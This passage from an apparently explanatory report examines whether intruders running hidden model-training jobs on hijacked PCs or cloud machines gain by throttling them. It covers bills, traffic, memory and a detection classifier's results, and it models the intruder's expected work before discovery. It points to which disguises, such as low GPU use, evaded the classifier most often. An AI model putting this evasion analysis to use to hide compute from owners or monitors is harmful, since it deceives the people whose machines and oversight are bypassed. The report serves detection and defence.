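| VRAM held while the model is loaded | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Throttling is most effective against the signs that people can notice themselves. The monthly electricity cost falls from $59 to about $15, which is easy to miss, and the room stays cooler. A power limit also keeps the fans quieter the whole time, whereas a lower duty cycle leaves the card just as hot and loud during any long stretch of work.

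A lower duty cycle doesn't reduce the owner's total cost, because it spreads the same electricity over 160 days. If the PC would otherwise have been off, the owner also pays for its idle power during the pauses. At 48 W, the idle power of Rahman and Tajdari's desktop, pauses totaling 120 days would add 138 kWh. Only a moderate power limit reduces the energy needed for the training itself.

Network traffic also remains conspicuous. Throttled to a quarter of its speed, the contributor's machine would still upload nearly as much in a day as an average cable household does in a month. If the run used four times as many machines to make up the time, each would upload about 64 GB a day. Total traffic would rise by about a fifth, because every machine takes part in every averaging round however little text it processes.

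Training needs the same amount of graphics card memory however slowly it runs. If the model stays loaded during a pause, an owner who checks a monitoring program would still see that the idle card's memory is nearly full.

The longer run also gives people more time to find it. A 40-day run overlaps with one or two monthly electricity bills, and a 160-day run with five or six. Over five months, an owner is more likely to reinstall the operating system, replace the graphics card, run out of disk space or ask a friend why the PC has become slow.

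On a rented cloud machine, throttling increases the bill, which is the most important sign of hidden training, because the provider charges for time. On the eight-A100 machine from the AWS break-in, a job that would take 30 days and cost $15,800 at full speed would take 120 days and cost about $63,000 at a quarter of the speed.

### How often a detector flags slowed training

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on disguised training, including training that had been slowed down. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier recognised as training. In the last column, the classifier's training data included other disguises but not the one being tested.

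| Kind of slowed training | Trained only on ordinary jobs | Retrained with this disguise | Retrained without this disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower clock speed | 36% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Added idle time (11 versions) | 19–100% | 100% | 97.6% on average |
| Low GPU use | 11% | 100% | 59.1% |

Slowing down training helped it evade detection fairly well when the classifier had not been trained on examples of disguised training, but hardly at all when it had been trained on the same disguise. Lower power readings alone do little to prevent detection, because the classifier does not use absolute power levels to distinguish training from inference.

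The 59.1% is the exception, but it comes from the first of the five rounds, when the classifier had only a couple of other disguises to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how well the final version would detect that disguise if it hadn't been trained on it. It would probably do better than 59.1%, since detection of unfamiliar disguises generally improved over the next three rounds.

The versions with added idle time were idle for up to 95% of the time, which leaves 5% of the speed. At that rate, Pluralis-8B's 40-day training run would take 800 days, or over two years, and the resulting model would be long out of date.

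These detection rates matter much more to a cloud provider, which could run such a classifier on all its machines, than to the owner of a gaming PC. The owner has no such program and relies on noise, heat and bills, all of which throttling does reduce.

### Expected work before discovery

Whether slowing down helps an intruder depends on how much it lowers the chance of discovery. If that chance is the same every day, the average time until discovery is one divided by the daily chance. The expected amount of training before then is:

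expected work = speed ÷ daily chance of discovery

Speed here is a fraction of full speed, so the answer is in full-speed days. The probabilities in the following examples are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a hidden run at full speed has a 2% chance of discovery each day. The intruder can expect 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 full-speed days of training. If running at a quarter of the speed halves the daily chance to 1%, the expected work is the equivalent of 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 full-speed days. The throttled run lasts twice as long on average, 100 days instead of 50, but completes half as much training. Throttling to this speed would break even only if the daily chance fell to 0.5%.

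That is a lot to ask, because much of the risk has nothing to do with speed. An antivirus update may recognise the malware that installed the training software, or somebody may notice an unfamiliar login. Write the daily chance as *a* + *b* × speed, where *a* is the part that stays constant and *b* × speed is the part that shrinks in proportion to the load. The expected work is then:

speed ÷ (*a* + *b* × speed)

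As long as *a* is above zero, this increases with speed, so under these assumptions slowing down always reduces the intruder's expected work.

The assumption that the second part shrinks in proportion is weak, because people don't notice noise that way. A fan may be inaudible from the next room until it passes a certain speed, and a small cut in power could then remove most of the risk. A moderate power limit also reduces throughput less than other kinds of throttling. An H100 limited to 400 W runs at 82% of full speed, so the daily chance has to fall only from 2% to 1.64% for the intruder to break even. A hidden run may therefore keep a card below its maximum power, and a card that runs well below its limit for weeks when it should be idle deserves as much attention from owners and administrators as one at full power.

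Expected work also overstates the value of the slow run if the intruder needs a finished model. At a 2% daily chance of discovery, a 40-day run has a 45% chance of finishing undiscovered (0.98⁴⁰). At a quarter of the speed and a 1% daily chance of discovery, the same run takes 160 days and has a 20% chance of finishing undiscovered (0.99¹⁶⁰).

Using more machines to make up for the lost speed can increase the number of discoveries. If each machine's owner has a 2% daily chance of discovering something, 100 hijacked machines lead to about two discoveries a day, while 400 machines at 1% lead to about four. The intruder may lose only one machine with each discovery, but it can also help investigators find the rest.

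### Why miners lose less

Throttling is an old practice in cryptojacking, and it slows a miner much less than it slows a training run. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) reports that about one in 500 of the million most popular websites started a miner in the visitor's browser as soon as the page opened. Most of these miners ran on the main processor and used code from a service called CoinHive.

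Miners of this type had a setting for using less than the whole processor. The script timed each hash and waited before starting the next. Musch and colleagues note that this controls the load only roughly, but a miner doesn't need precision because the pool pays for hashes individually. If the pool sets a target that one hash in 256 will meet, each accepted result earns credit for 256 hashes, however long the miner took to find it. A miner running at a quarter of the speed earns about a quarter of the money, and no other machine has to wait for it.

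The simple formula therefore works almost perfectly for mining. The synchronisation factor is close to 1, so 400 machines at a quarter of the duty cycle earn about as much as 100 at full speed. A miner that stops for a week can restart within seconds by requesting a new job from the pool. A power limit may also slow mining on graphics cards less than it slows most training, because currencies like Ethereum Classic depend mainly on memory lookups, and a limit slows memory least. This is an inference from the H200 tests, which included no mining.

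Some cryptojackers throttle their mining and others don't. ESEA's miner stopped when the player came back to the computer, and Gangwal and colleagues mention other cryptojackers that do the same. The intruders in the AWS mining campaign tried to rent as many machines as each account allowed. Even so, Gangwal and colleagues assumed that criminals would avoid throttling, because every hash they give up is lost profit.

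The owner of a PC notices when it slows down, so a gentler miner may last much longer and do more work in total. In the WebGL experiment on website visitors, far fewer people complained about the gentler miner, so it may have done more total work despite its lower speed, although the two groups differed in more than speed. In a cloud account, by contrast, the rental charges are the same however gently the machines run, so a miner does best by earning as much as possible before somebody closes the account.

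A criminal also loses less when caught mining than when caught training a model. If the owner finds the mining software after 20 days, the criminal can keep the earnings that the pool has already paid out. A criminal who loses all the machines 20 days into a 40-day training run has a half-trained model at best, and only if they stored a recent copy elsewhere.
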